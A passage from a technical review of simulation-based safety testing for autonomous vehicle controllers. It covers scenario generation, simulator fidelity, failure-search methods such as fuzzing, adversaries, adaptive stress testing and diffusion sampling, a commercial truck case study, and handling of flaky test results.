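The researchers sorted the 235 crash records by road type, the movement of each vehicle and whether there were roadworks. Only 14 of the 25 possible combinations occurred, and one of them, two vehicles going straight through an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 crashes. To avoid testing the same situation repeatedly, they grouped the records into 20 clusters and made one scenario from each. For each scenario, a language model rewrote the crash description to suit the simulator and turned it into positions, speeds and manoeuvres. If the first run ended without a collision, the model adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together.

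Of the 20 scenarios, 17 fully matched their crash type. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it. The four scenarios that ended in a collision at the first attempt all contained traffic cones, although only 9 of the 235 crashes involved roadworks. These failures are to be expected because the controller was a simple car-following rule, but a test set that matched the frequencies in the crash records would have included almost no scenarios with cones.

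Crash records show how earlier controllers failed, but a new controller may fail differently. Where a record had no useful description, the language model generated one, so some of the crashes treated as real are partly invented.

### Specifications drafted by language models

A team can also describe a scenario in words and have a language model write the formal version. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, built a system that does this in four steps:

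1. A language model turns the description into formulas in signal temporal logic. Each formula names the one vehicle it may move.
2. A program checks the draft and returns any errors to the model, up to three times.
3. A solver takes an existing traffic scene and makes a small change to the other car's path that creates the danger, while the ego vehicle drives on as if nothing had happened.
4. The solver computes a safe response for the ego vehicle, starting 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible. This proves that the crash is avoidable.

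In their cut-in, the other car must settle within half a metre of the lane's centre, 1 to 15 metres ahead of where the ego vehicle would have been. The danger counts as visible once the other car has moved half a metre sideways for 0.4 seconds.

With specifications the researchers prepared themselves, the system produced a valid scenario in 71% of 400 attempts, compared with 57% for a conventional method that adds up hand-weighted goals. The most important rule was that each formula moves only one vehicle. Without it, the rate fell to 1%, because the solver kept the ego vehicle safe by moving the other car out of its way.

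Drafting by language models was much less reliable. Six models produced valid scenarios in 152 of 698 attempts when they wrote specifications, and in 100 of 698 when they wrote optimisation code. In the comparison that the researchers had fixed in advance, however, the advantage of specifications was only 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14, so they may not be better than code. In a separate trial, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 common types of crash, but exactly one for four of those 11 types.

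### Catalogues and the controller's own code

ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing, can help check what a set of scenarios leaves out. Zeng and colleagues describe how it divides motorway traffic by three road sections (main road, merge and exit), two ego behaviours (keeping the lane and changing it) and four movements of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up and slowing down). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 critical scenarios, plus others for motorcycles, pedestrians and obstacles. They compared this list with their own scenarios, produced from recorded data, and found that theirs included cut-ins and slowing lead vehicles but no cut-outs or followers that speed up. The list does not provide the ranges to search, and its 24 scenarios cover only motorways.

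A team with access to the controller's code can look for the points where its behaviour switches. If the planner brakes only when the time to collision is under 2 seconds, tests at 1.9 and 2.1 seconds are more useful than tests at 5 and 6. An earlier study of four open autopilots found failures at this kind of switch. The approach works for rules that a programmer wrote, but a large neural network has few readable thresholds. Inspecting the code also can't reveal a rule that the programmers forgot to write.

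### What each type of simulator can reveal

The simplest simulators, such as the widely used research platform CommonRoad, show traffic from above, with each vehicle as a moving rectangle. The planner receives exact positions, so a crash indicates a planning fault rather than a missed detection. For the same reason, the sun in the five-parameter grid would have no effect in such a simulator, so a tenth of the tests would give the same information as the full grid.

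Game-engine simulators draw the world in three dimensions and feed the images to the controller. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator that many researchers use. Testers can choose the sensors and the weather, so they can look for perception errors and for failures in how the planner handles those errors. However, a controller trained on real images may fail because the simulated streets and cars look unrealistic.

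Reconstructed scenes reduce this problem. Software builds a three-dimensional model of a real street from recorded images and renders what the cameras would see as the ego vehicle takes its own path. NVIDIA's AlpaSim runs the renderer, the controller and the physics as separate services, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), so a team can replace the renderer with a model that generates video. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes a similar simulator with more than 300 scenarios, but its images get worse far from the recorded viewpoints and very close to objects, which are the views a controller gets when it swerves or nearly hits something.

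Rendering errors can change a controller's plan even on the recorded path. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller's plans from real images with its plans from reconstructed images of the same moments. The reconstruction blurred lane edges and shifted the detected vehicles. The planned path moved by 0.61 metres on average, and its end point, four seconds ahead, moved by 1.60 metres. A team can run the same comparison on its own controller before trusting any failure that depends on a small margin.

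The simulator can strongly affect the results. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four published controllers in 433 AlpaSim scenes. None had trained in AlpaSim, and each failed at least half of the scenes. Gao and colleagues conclude that these scores reflect the gap between simulated and real images as much as the quality of the driving. Their own controller spun the car in 32 scenes when they passed its planned path straight to the simulator's control module, which steered sharply whenever the path required more braking than the car had. Adding a layer between the two to set the speed eliminated the spins.

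Computing time per run also differs greatly. In measurements by Wu and colleagues, reconstructed images took 0.13 to 0.45 seconds per step. At ten steps a second, a 20-second run would spend 26 to 90 seconds on images, and the 54,800 cut-ins would take 16 to 57 days on one machine. A video-generating model took 726 seconds to predict four seconds ahead, which is about an hour per run and six years for the whole set. Wu and colleagues' own method skips images and predicts the controller's internal picture of the scene in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. However, they have to retrain it for each controller, and it is a poor way to look for missed detections because it works from the true positions of other vehicles.

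A sensible compromise is to search in a fast, simplified simulator and rerun the failures in a slower, more realistic one. This saves time but misses any failures that the simplified simulator cannot produce.

### Traffic that reacts and traffic that follows a script

In AlpaSim's standard test, other cars repeat their recorded movements. Gao and colleagues found that when their controller stopped correctly but set off later than the human driver had, the car behind drove into it. A real driver would probably have waited. Replayed traffic can also produce false failures when the controller is ahead of the human driver. In 31 of 35 front collisions for which the human's timing was known, the controller was ahead, by a median of 2 seconds, so it met cars that the human had never met, and some of their drivers might have braked.

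Tests with scripted cars can also miss failures. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) show an autonomous vehicle avoiding a scripted car. When a second autonomous vehicle replaces that car, with the same start and destination, the two vehicles respond to each other and collide.

If the simulated drivers in reactive traffic are too careful, they brake to compensate for the controller's mistakes and the run passes. Scripted cars are also easier to use in counterfactual replay, since they do the same thing each time. Running each failure with both reactive and scripted traffic shows which failures depend on the other cars' behaviour.

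### How a failure stays hidden

A controller that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starting half a second after the other car crosses the line, crashes in 8 of the 548 combinations of speeds and gap if the lane-change time and the sun make no difference to it. Seven of these have a closing speed of 9 metres per second and a gap of 11 metres, and one has a closing speed of 21 metres per second and a gap of 47 metres.

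If the team had chosen gaps of 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 60 metres, the controller would have passed all 54,800 tests. It would also have passed every test if the team had kept the original grid but started the gaps at 17 metres and the other car's speed at 14 metres per second. The results would not have shown that moving the grid by one metre would produce crashes.

A missing parameter has the same effect. The grid assumes a dry road. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second and a gap of 35 metres, the controller stops closing in with almost 9 metres to spare. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35.6 metres and crashes. This is a valid failure because a controller with the regulation's reaction time of 0.35 seconds would need only 33.4 metres, but the dry-road tests miss it.

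Some published test sets leave out whole types of scenario. Parashar and Fan instructed their language model not to create rear-end or head-on collisions, so their 20 scenarios provide no evidence about either. Zeng and colleagues got no valid scenarios from 24 attempts to generate two cars crossing at a junction, because the drafted specifications confined the other car to the ego vehicle's road. Someone who saw only the finished set could wrongly take the absence of junction crashes as evidence that the controller handles junctions safely.

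In their cut-in tests, changing one condition raised the failure rate of Flow Planner, a learned planner, from 9% to 58% in the same 62 traffic scenes. For the higher figure, the researchers required the other car to brake to a standstill after cutting in, so sharply that the ego vehicle would need to decelerate at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind it.

The best way to check the search space is to run the search on a controller with a known fault. For example, a team could delay the braking by half a second or make the controller ignore wet roads. If the search doesn't find the planted fault, then finding no failures in the real controller is little evidence that it is safe.

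## Searching for conditions that make the controller fail

Every search repeatedly chooses a test case, runs it and scores the result. Random sampling chooses each test without using earlier scores. The other methods use those scores to find tests closer to failure, but they need more than a simulator and an oracle. Some need control over the other car at every moment, and some need a model of how likely each disturbance is.

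### Random sampling

In random sampling, the tester draws each value from its range, or from the probability model p(x) if there is one, and runs the resulting scenario. The controller that brakes after half a second crashes in 8 of the 548 combinations in the cut-in grid, so each draw has a 1.46% chance of a crash, and 204 draws give a 95% chance of at least one. At 240 runs an hour, that takes 51 minutes, so a more complex search isn't worth the effort.

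Random testing can take a long time to find rare failures. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a simulated car over 15,000 runs to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of different grip. They then ran ten random searches, each ending when it found a failure. The searches took 30,298 runs on average, ranging from 518 to 131,188. In seven of the ten, a tester who stopped after 15,000 runs would have found no failures and might have called the controller safe.

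They reduced the number of simulation runs needed to find a failure by using the failures that had occurred during training. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. For each test, they drew many starting conditions, which takes almost no computation, and simulated only the one with the highest predicted chance. This took an average of 24 runs per failure. They also fitted a set of bell curves to the earlier failures and drew new tests from those, which took an average of 6 runs per failure.

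These savings are very large, but the method needs records from the controller's training, which outside testers rarely have. It also searches mostly under conditions where earlier versions of the controller failed. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's quality varied a lot with how the training had gone.

### Genetic search and fuzzing

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of test cases and breeds new ones from those that came closest to failure. It needs a score that shows how close each run came, such as the smallest gap between the cars. It works as follows:

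1. Run a starting population, usually random, and score each test.
2. Pick pairs of parents, favouring those with low scores.
3. Make each child by combining values from both parents (crossover).
4. Change some of the child's values slightly (mutation).
5. Run the children, keep the best tests and repeat.

For the half-second controller, the smallest gap is g − 0.5c − c²/12, where g is the gap at the lane line and c is the closing speed. Crossover can turn two passes into a crash:

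| Test | Ego vehicle (m/s) | Other car (m/s) | Gap (m) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 29 | 24 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Second parent | 31 | 22 | 17 | 5.75 |
| Child: speeds from the second, gap from the first | 31 | 22 | 11 | −0.25 (crash) |

If the oracle returned only pass or fail, both parents would get the same result as a test with a gap of 59 metres, and the algorithm would be no more likely to select them.

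Fuzzing is a software testing technique that repeatedly alters existing inputs to provoke failures. Many fuzzers for driving controllers use a genetic algorithm to choose the alterations. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents one such fuzzer, AutoFuzz, designed to address two sources of waste.

Random alterations often produce scenes that the simulator rejects, so AutoFuzz builds only scenes that the simulator's programming interface allows. To avoid tests that pass or repeat a known failure, AutoFuzz trains a neural network after each generation on all earlier runs to predict which candidates will cause a new violation, and it runs only the most promising ones. Where the network is less confident, AutoFuzz adjusts the candidate's values slightly to raise the prediction, then moves the result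 to the nearest scene that the simulator accepts.

Across four controllers and two simulators, AutoFuzz found on average 10 to 39% more unique violations per scenario than the best competing method. A violation counts as unique only if its starting scene differs from earlier ones by a user-set threshold, so the percentages partly depend on it. The gain is useful when each run takes minutes, but a team could still find most of the violations without AutoFuzz's extra components.

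Lack of access to suitable scenarios and infrastructure is often the bigger obstacle. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry, thought AutoFuzz was promising. But many of their scenarios are replays of recorded drives, which they can't freely alter, and their infrastructure doesn't yet support this kind of search on a large scale.

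### Searching around near misses

Most runs in a fuzzing campaign pass. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, cite earlier results in which AV-Fuzzer found 50 failures in 1,000 simulations and DriveFuzz found 19 violations in six hours. Fuzzers usually generate and evaluate tests in a single loop, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves little room for reusing in one strategy what was learned with another.

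Foresee, the tool that Naziri and Stocco presented in December 2025, makes use of the runs that passed. It predicts where a run came close to a collision and searches there:

1. Run a test that the controller passes, and record how every road user moved.
2. Pick out vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and pedestrians who came within 50.
3. Check which of them crossed the ego vehicle's path. For the rest, vary the ego vehicle's path slightly and check whether it would have passed within 2 metres of them.
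4. Rank these moments by risk, take up to four per test, and cut out the 3 or 5 seconds on either side of each.
5. Run four altered versions of each clip. In these, the nearest road user steers differently or becomes another model of vehicle, which may be faster.

The researchers tested two learned controllers, InterFuser and Transfuser, on routes that each had completed without a collision. They compared Foresee with a version that picked moments at random and one that used SelfOracle, a tool that flags camera images unlike those it was trained on. With ten-second clips, the average numbers of collisions were:

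| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser (1,116 runs) | Transfuser (695 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |

The advantage over random choice is clear for InterFuser, but the difference is very small for Transfuser. InterFuser's published failure rate of 34% is the number of collisions divided by the number of risky moments. Each moment was run four times, so the rate per run is about 8%.

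Foresee finds collisions much faster than a thorough search, but it misses many of them. When Naziri and Stocco altered the run around every second, they found 233 collisions for InterFuser in 66.5 hours, or 3.5 an hour. Foresee, which alters the run only around the risky seconds, found 40% as many, 94 in 6.4 hours, or almost 15 an hour. Foresee was also useful after another fuzzer, DriveFuzz, had run. DriveFuzz found 33 failures on InterFuser's routes in two rounds, and Foresee found 31 more in tests where DriveFuzz had found none.

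Foresee's weak point is the validity of the failures it finds. It draws the new steering angle from the whole range that the simulator accepts, and the researchers treat anything the simulator accepts as realistic. About 70 of the 94 InterFuser collisions were sideways collisions with another vehicle, as one would expect if neighbouring cars suddenly swerved. A team using Foresee should therefore replay each collision with a reference driver before counting it against the controller.

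### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

A genetic search usually fixes the other car's actions before the run starts, whereas an adversary chooses them during the run. At each step, the adversary observes the positions and speeds of both cars and picks an action, such as changing lane or slowing down. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the tester sets the reward to favour crashes.

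An adversary can find failures that ordinary tests miss. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), a lead vehicle trained as an adversary caused failures in two learned controllers that had not collided in ten hours of tests with manually designed manoeuvres. The comparison favours the adversary, because the study simulated more than 8,000 hours of driving in all, and longer manual testing might also have found failures.

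Reinforcement learning does not always outperform random testing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated a study in which it had done so. Once they removed a distortion in how the original study measured collisions, reinforcement learning did no better than random testing. They attributed this to a reward whose parts conflicted or carried no useful information, and to an algorithm that had to divide continuous speeds and distances into coarse steps. An agent without these problems did outperform random testing.

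Dynasto, the tool from Humeniuk and colleagues whose validity rules discard crashes caused by the other car, combines an adversary with a genetic search. The adversary earns a small reward at every step in which it is closer to the ego vehicle than the safe minimum:

step reward = (safe distance − actual distance) / safe distance.

If the safe distance is 32.5 metres and the actual distance is 20, the step reward is 0.38. A valid crash adds 30. An invalid crash subtracts a fifth of the difference between the safe and actual distances at the moment of the unsafe manoeuvre, which here is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5.

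With these numbers, an adversary that spends ten steps at 20 metres and then causes an invalid crash still earns about 1.3, while one that keeps a safe distance earns nothing. The penalty alone would therefore not stop the adversary from causing invalid crashes, but the much larger bonus for valid ones steers it away from them.

Dynasto uses 3,000 of its 4,000 evaluations to train the adversary, with both cars starting at 25 metres per second and the other car 32 to 80 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. It uses the remaining 1,000 to search over starting conditions. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 varies each car's position, lane, target lane, heading and speed, and selects which recorded failure to replay. During the replay, the other car repeats its recorded actions, but the controller computes the ego vehicle's actions again.

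In tests on two learned controllers, this split found 60 to 70% more valid failures than a validity-aware adversary given the whole budget. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the gain for the second controller was 78%. The adversary had evidently already found many of the failures that its narrow range of starting conditions could produce, so the last quarter of the budget was more productive elsewhere.

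A genetic algorithm with fixed actions beat an earlier adversary that could react but earned the same reward for any crash, valid or not, so a good reward mattered more here than the ability to react. Humeniuk and colleagues also tested a version that searched over starting conditions while the adversary was still training. Dynasto found 11% more failures than this version on the first controller and about 78% more on the second, and its results varied less between runs. All of these results come from a simple overhead simulator with two cars on a two-lane motorway, so the percentages may not carry over to busier traffic.

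### Adaptive stress testing

An adversary rewarded only for valid crashes might still rely on events that almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

The simulator has to offer three functions, according to Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. One resets the run, another applies a disturbance and moves time forward by one step, and the third checks whether the run has ended. The controller can remain a black box, but the tester needs a probability model for the disturbances. The total reward for a run is

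log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T) − penalty,

where a₁ to a_T are the disturbances at each step. The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is a large constant plus, in most versions, an amount that grows with the distance between the vehicle and whatever it might have hit.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the whole sequence is, if each step is independent of the others. Suppose that a sensor's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An error of *a* metres then adds −0.92 − *a*²/2 to the sum. Ten errors of 1 metre total −14.2, while one error of 5 metres and nine of zero total −21.7. If both sequences cause a crash, the ten small errors score higher because they are e^7.5, or about 1,800, times as likely. If only the sequence with the 5-metre error causes a crash, it scores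 higher, because a penalty of 10,000 for the other sequence far exceeds the difference of 7.5.

The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The method found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the error in the car's sensors. The paper compared Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and explores the promising branches, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. Reinforcement learning found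 failures that were more likely to occur in all three scenarios. In the first, it needed 800,000 simulator steps, compared with 491 million for the tree search.

The step counts exaggerate the gap because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps one tree search took to find a collision by 100, to allow for the method's randomness. A single search took about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario and only 18,500 in the second, where the pedestrian was already heading for a collision. When a failure is easy to reach, the tree search might find a first crash in fewer steps.

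Finding the most likely failure would be valuable because no other failure could be more likely. However, reinforcement learning can settle on a failure that is only more likely than similar ones, and the results don't show whether it has. The result also depends on p(x), which many simulators don't supply. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose estimating p(x) by running the simulator several times, comparing the perception software's position estimates with the true positions, and fitting a model to the differences. This avoids modelling errors in every pixel or laser return. They also add the closing speed to the reward, which should reduce the number of computationally demanding runs.

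### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Adaptive stress testing looks for one failure. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) tries to produce many, each about as often as it would occur among real failures. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, set out the steps:

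1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), run them and record how close each came to failure.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the least safe 30%, falls below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on the recorded sequences and their scores, so that it can generate a sequence for any requested score.
4. Request new sequences with scores between the threshold and failure, and run them.
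5. Lower the threshold to fit the new runs, retrain on all the sequences below it, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

The search can start even if none of the random runs ends in a crash. Suppose the score is the smallest distance between two cars, and the first 500 random runs never get closer than 3 metres. If 150 of them come within 8 metres, the threshold is 8 metres. The next batch, generated by requesting scores between 0 and 8 metres, might have 150 runs within 4 metres, and the batch after that might contain the first crashes.

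Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended this to any starting position at an intersection. To learn what the real failures looked like, they first ran random tests on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the other car came from the south, the same direction as the ego vehicle, 707 million runs produced 1,028 failures. The diffusion model reached a failure rate of 21% in that scenario. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a single bell curve to the least safe runs, found no failures.

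The benefit was far smaller where failures were more common. When the other car came from the north, random sampling found a failure in every 1,300 runs, and the diffusion model found one in every 210 after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method found one in every 77, but a search can reach a higher rate simply by finding the easiest failure repeatedly. The cross-entropy method's failures covered only 48% of the variety in the real ones, compared with 90% for the diffusion model.

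### A commercial truck controller

Nearly all of these results come from simple or academic controllers, which fail fairly easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues, a team that includes engineers from the trucking company Torc Robotics, tested a commercial trucking system in July 2026 (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In their main scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway.

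The only disturbance is an error in where the truck perceives the nearest vehicle to be. At each step, the error along the road and the error across it each follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations of

along the road: 0.02 × distance ahead + 1 metre,

across the road: 0.00625 × sideways distance + 0.2 metres.

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, these are 2 metres and 0.22 metres.

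The researchers treat these figures as the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring them on real sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one, so a team can run the search before choosing its sensors. But a bell curve has no largest value, so the search can inject errors far larger than a sensor within the specification would normally produce. The argument therefore only works for crashes whose noise is reasonably likely under the model.

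For adaptive stress testing, the reward was zero for a crash and log p(a) at each ordinary step. A run without a crash cost 5,000, plus 1,000 times the smallest distance between the truck and another vehicle. The adversary trained for 1,000 runs. DiFS used the smallest distance as its score and kept the least safe 30%. It started from 500 random runs and trained on 500 more. The researchers then evaluated both methods on new runs:

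| | Random sampling | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs that crashed | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise in crashes | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Typical relative speed at impact | none | 12.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| Computing cost per crash | none | 2.3 cents | 52 cents |

Random sampling took 26 hours and found no failures in a commercial controller. Under the same kind of test, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula common in academic studies, crashed in 40.1% of runs. Results from that model are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to make a commercial controller fail.

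Warner and colleagues write that both methods found failures in just 300 runs. That count excludes training, which brings the total for each method to 1,300 runs. It also excludes tuning the adversary, which took another 4,500 runs (15 settings at 300 runs each). Diffusion sampling still did well, since it used fewer runs in total than random sampling and found crashes in both training and evaluation.

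Adaptive stress testing crashed the truck almost every time, but with very improbable noise. If the log-probabilities are natural logarithms over similar numbers of steps, its average crash was about 10^599 times less likely than the average DiFS crash. Its failures also followed a single pattern, in which the error shifted the other vehicle to the right and then to the left, although only the leftward shift was needed to cause a crash. The same trained adversary crashed the truck in all 200 runs when the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away. This suggests that the controller has a real weakness to this pattern of error, though sensors are unlikely to produce it by chance.

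The noise in the DiFS crashes was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs. Random sampling still found no crashes, because only a tiny share of the vast number of equally likely noise sequences push the truck into the other vehicle.

DiFS produced nine crashes and ten near misses. Nine crashes out of 300 is 3.0%, not the published 3.1%. Warner and colleagues class four of the crashes as physically unavoidable because stopping would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. They attribute the other five to the planner.

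That division is doubtful, because a truck that brakes too late also ends up needing to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared. On average, the required deceleration passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision had already fallen below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have prevented some of the four collisions.

Another weakness of the noise model is that it scores each step separately. An error that persists for several seconds therefore counts as extremely improbable, even though a badly calibrated sensor could produce one continuously. A team that repeats this study should include a constant offset among the disturbances.

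### How a bad search shows in its results

An adversary can earn its reward without exposing a fault in the controller. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), an adversary merging on a motorway sometimes broke traffic rules and drove into the ego vehicle, though it also caused a crash while obeying the rules. In the pedestrian-crossing study by Koren and colleagues, the pedestrian walked into the car in two of the three scenarios. The car was to blame only in the other scenario, because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

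A search that exploits its reward produces many crashes, but few pass the validity check. Often the ego vehicle is stationary or already braking hard at contact. The remedy is to change the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* counts a crash only if the car responded improperly, under the RSS rules, for more than a set share of the run. The car was not at fault in most crashes found with the original reward, but it behaved improperly in every crash found with the new one, and in most of those for over a quarter of the run.

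Collapse onto one failure is easier to miss, because the failure rate looks excellent. Delecki and colleagues compared methods on a simulated lunar lander whose real failures they had mapped with two billion random runs. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of its runs but covered only 3% of the variety in the real failures. DiFS had a failure rate of 67% and covered 88% of the variety. A search that has collapsed produces nearly the same disturbances in every crash, and finds a different failure each time it restarts from a new random seed. The simplest remedy is to restart the search several times. Another is to reward the search according to how far each new crash's path is from those of earlier crashes. Grouping the failures afterwards shows whether either remedy worked.

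An ineffective search can make an unsafe controller look safe. In the truck study, raising the search's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the crash rate from 96% to 3%. A team that had tried only the second value might have concluded that the truck hardly ever failed. The tester should plot the best score so far and the number of new, distinct failures per hundred runs. If the score stops improving before any failure appears, the search is probably stuck. The tester should also count the tests the simulator rejected, and compare the search with random sampling that uses the same total number of runs, including the search's training and tuning runs.

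### Choosing a method

Whatever the purpose, start with about 300 random runs. If several fail, repair those faults first, since a cleverer search would mostly find them again. If none fails, the failure rate under that sampling is below 1% with 95% confidence, and a guided search is worth setting up. The choice then depends on what the team wants and what it can control:

| Purpose | Access needed | Method | Runs in the studies above |
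|---|---|---|---|
| Find faults to repair | Starting conditions and a graded score | Genetic search or fuzzing | 1,000 for AV-Fuzzer |
| Get more from tests that passed | Ability to restart a run midway | Foresee | Four short runs per risky moment |
| Find faults that depend on how another car reacts | Control of that car at every step | Adversary, then genetic search over starting conditions | 4,000 for Dynasto |
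| Find the likeliest failure | Control at every step and p(x) | Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 for the truck, plus tuning |
| Collect varied, likely failures | Control at every step and p(x) | DiFS | 1,000 for the truck, up to 100,000 elsewhere |

Without a trustworthy p(x), the last two methods lose their main advantage, and an adversary with strict validity rules is the better choice. The crash rates from these searches don't measure how often the controller would fail on the road, which has to be calculated separately.

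When runs are slow, the best method may not be the one in the table. A run in the truck study took about 47 seconds, so one machine could complete 1,000 training runs in 13 hours. With a video-generating simulator that takes an hour per run, the same training would take six weeks. A team that has time for only a few hundred such runs should search in a faster simulator first. If the failures appear only in the slow simulator, Foresee's short clips or a genetic search that uses a predictor to screen candidates will make better use of the available time than an adversary that takes a thousand runs to train.

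## Removing duplicates and sorting failures into categories

A search can produce hundreds of failure cases, many of them nearly identical. Sorting them into categories shows how many different problems the controller has, but a failure is only worth sorting if it happens again when the team reruns the scenario.

### What to store for each fail case

The team should store every parameter value, the random seeds, the controller and simulator versions, and each disturbance with its timing. Humeniuk and colleagues also record the positions, speeds and actions of both cars throughout the run to compare failures later. Passing runs are worth storing too, since some sorting methods need them. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) describes a testing framework for the CARLA simulator that saves a log file for every test case.

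The simulator may not produce the settings a tester asks for. CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene (*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, 2025). The team should therefore log the position of every road user as soon as the scene loads.

### Replaying failures to find unstable verdicts

Rerunning a test with identical settings can give a different result. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same learned controller. The number of violations changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator which they tested with a different controller, this happened in 3 of 1,000 scenarios. These figures include scenarios that fail in every run but with a varying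 number of violations, so the share that switch between pass and fail is probably lower.

Other measurements vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were unstable, depending on the definition of failure. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports a share as high as 74% in some set-ups. A team therefore has to measure this share on its own simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run.

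One of their least stable scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway. In one replay, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle before cutting in, and a severe collision left the ego vehicle unable to continue. In another, the other car was still behind when it cut in. The cars touched at a lower relative speed, and the ego vehicle finished its route. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that most of the instability comes from how CARLA sets up the scene. Comparing the logged starting positions would reveal many of the replays that began differently.

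Suppose a team replays each fail case ten times and calls it stable if at least eight replays fail. A case that fails 90% of the time has a 93% chance of being called stable, and one that fails half the time has a 5% chance. If the team instead used three replays and required all of them to fail, the second case would be called stable 12.5% of the time. The original run shouldn't count towards the total, because the search selected it for having failed.

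Replaying fail cases is slow. The CARLA runs in the causal inference study took about 13 minutes on average, so replaying 200 fail cases ten times each would take 18 days on one machine. The team could replay every case three times, which would take five and a half days, and then replay further only those with mixed results. Amini and colleagues instead trained classifiers to flag unstable tests from a single run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting only the verdicts they agree on. This also removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it would reject a real failure that the other simulator is too simple to reproduce.

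Unstable tests seem worth keeping, although some researchers discard them. Real traffic varies too, and a controller that crashes in four of ten almost identical cut-ins probably has very little safety margin. The team should keep such a case with its failure rate and drop it only if the simulator caused the failure.

Someone has to watch a recording of at least one failure from each group, because a failure that repeats in every replay can still come from a bug. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 40 of 128 scenarios were unstable. In the worst one, a bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier in all ten runs, and CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. If the count had been the same each time, the scenario would have looked stable.

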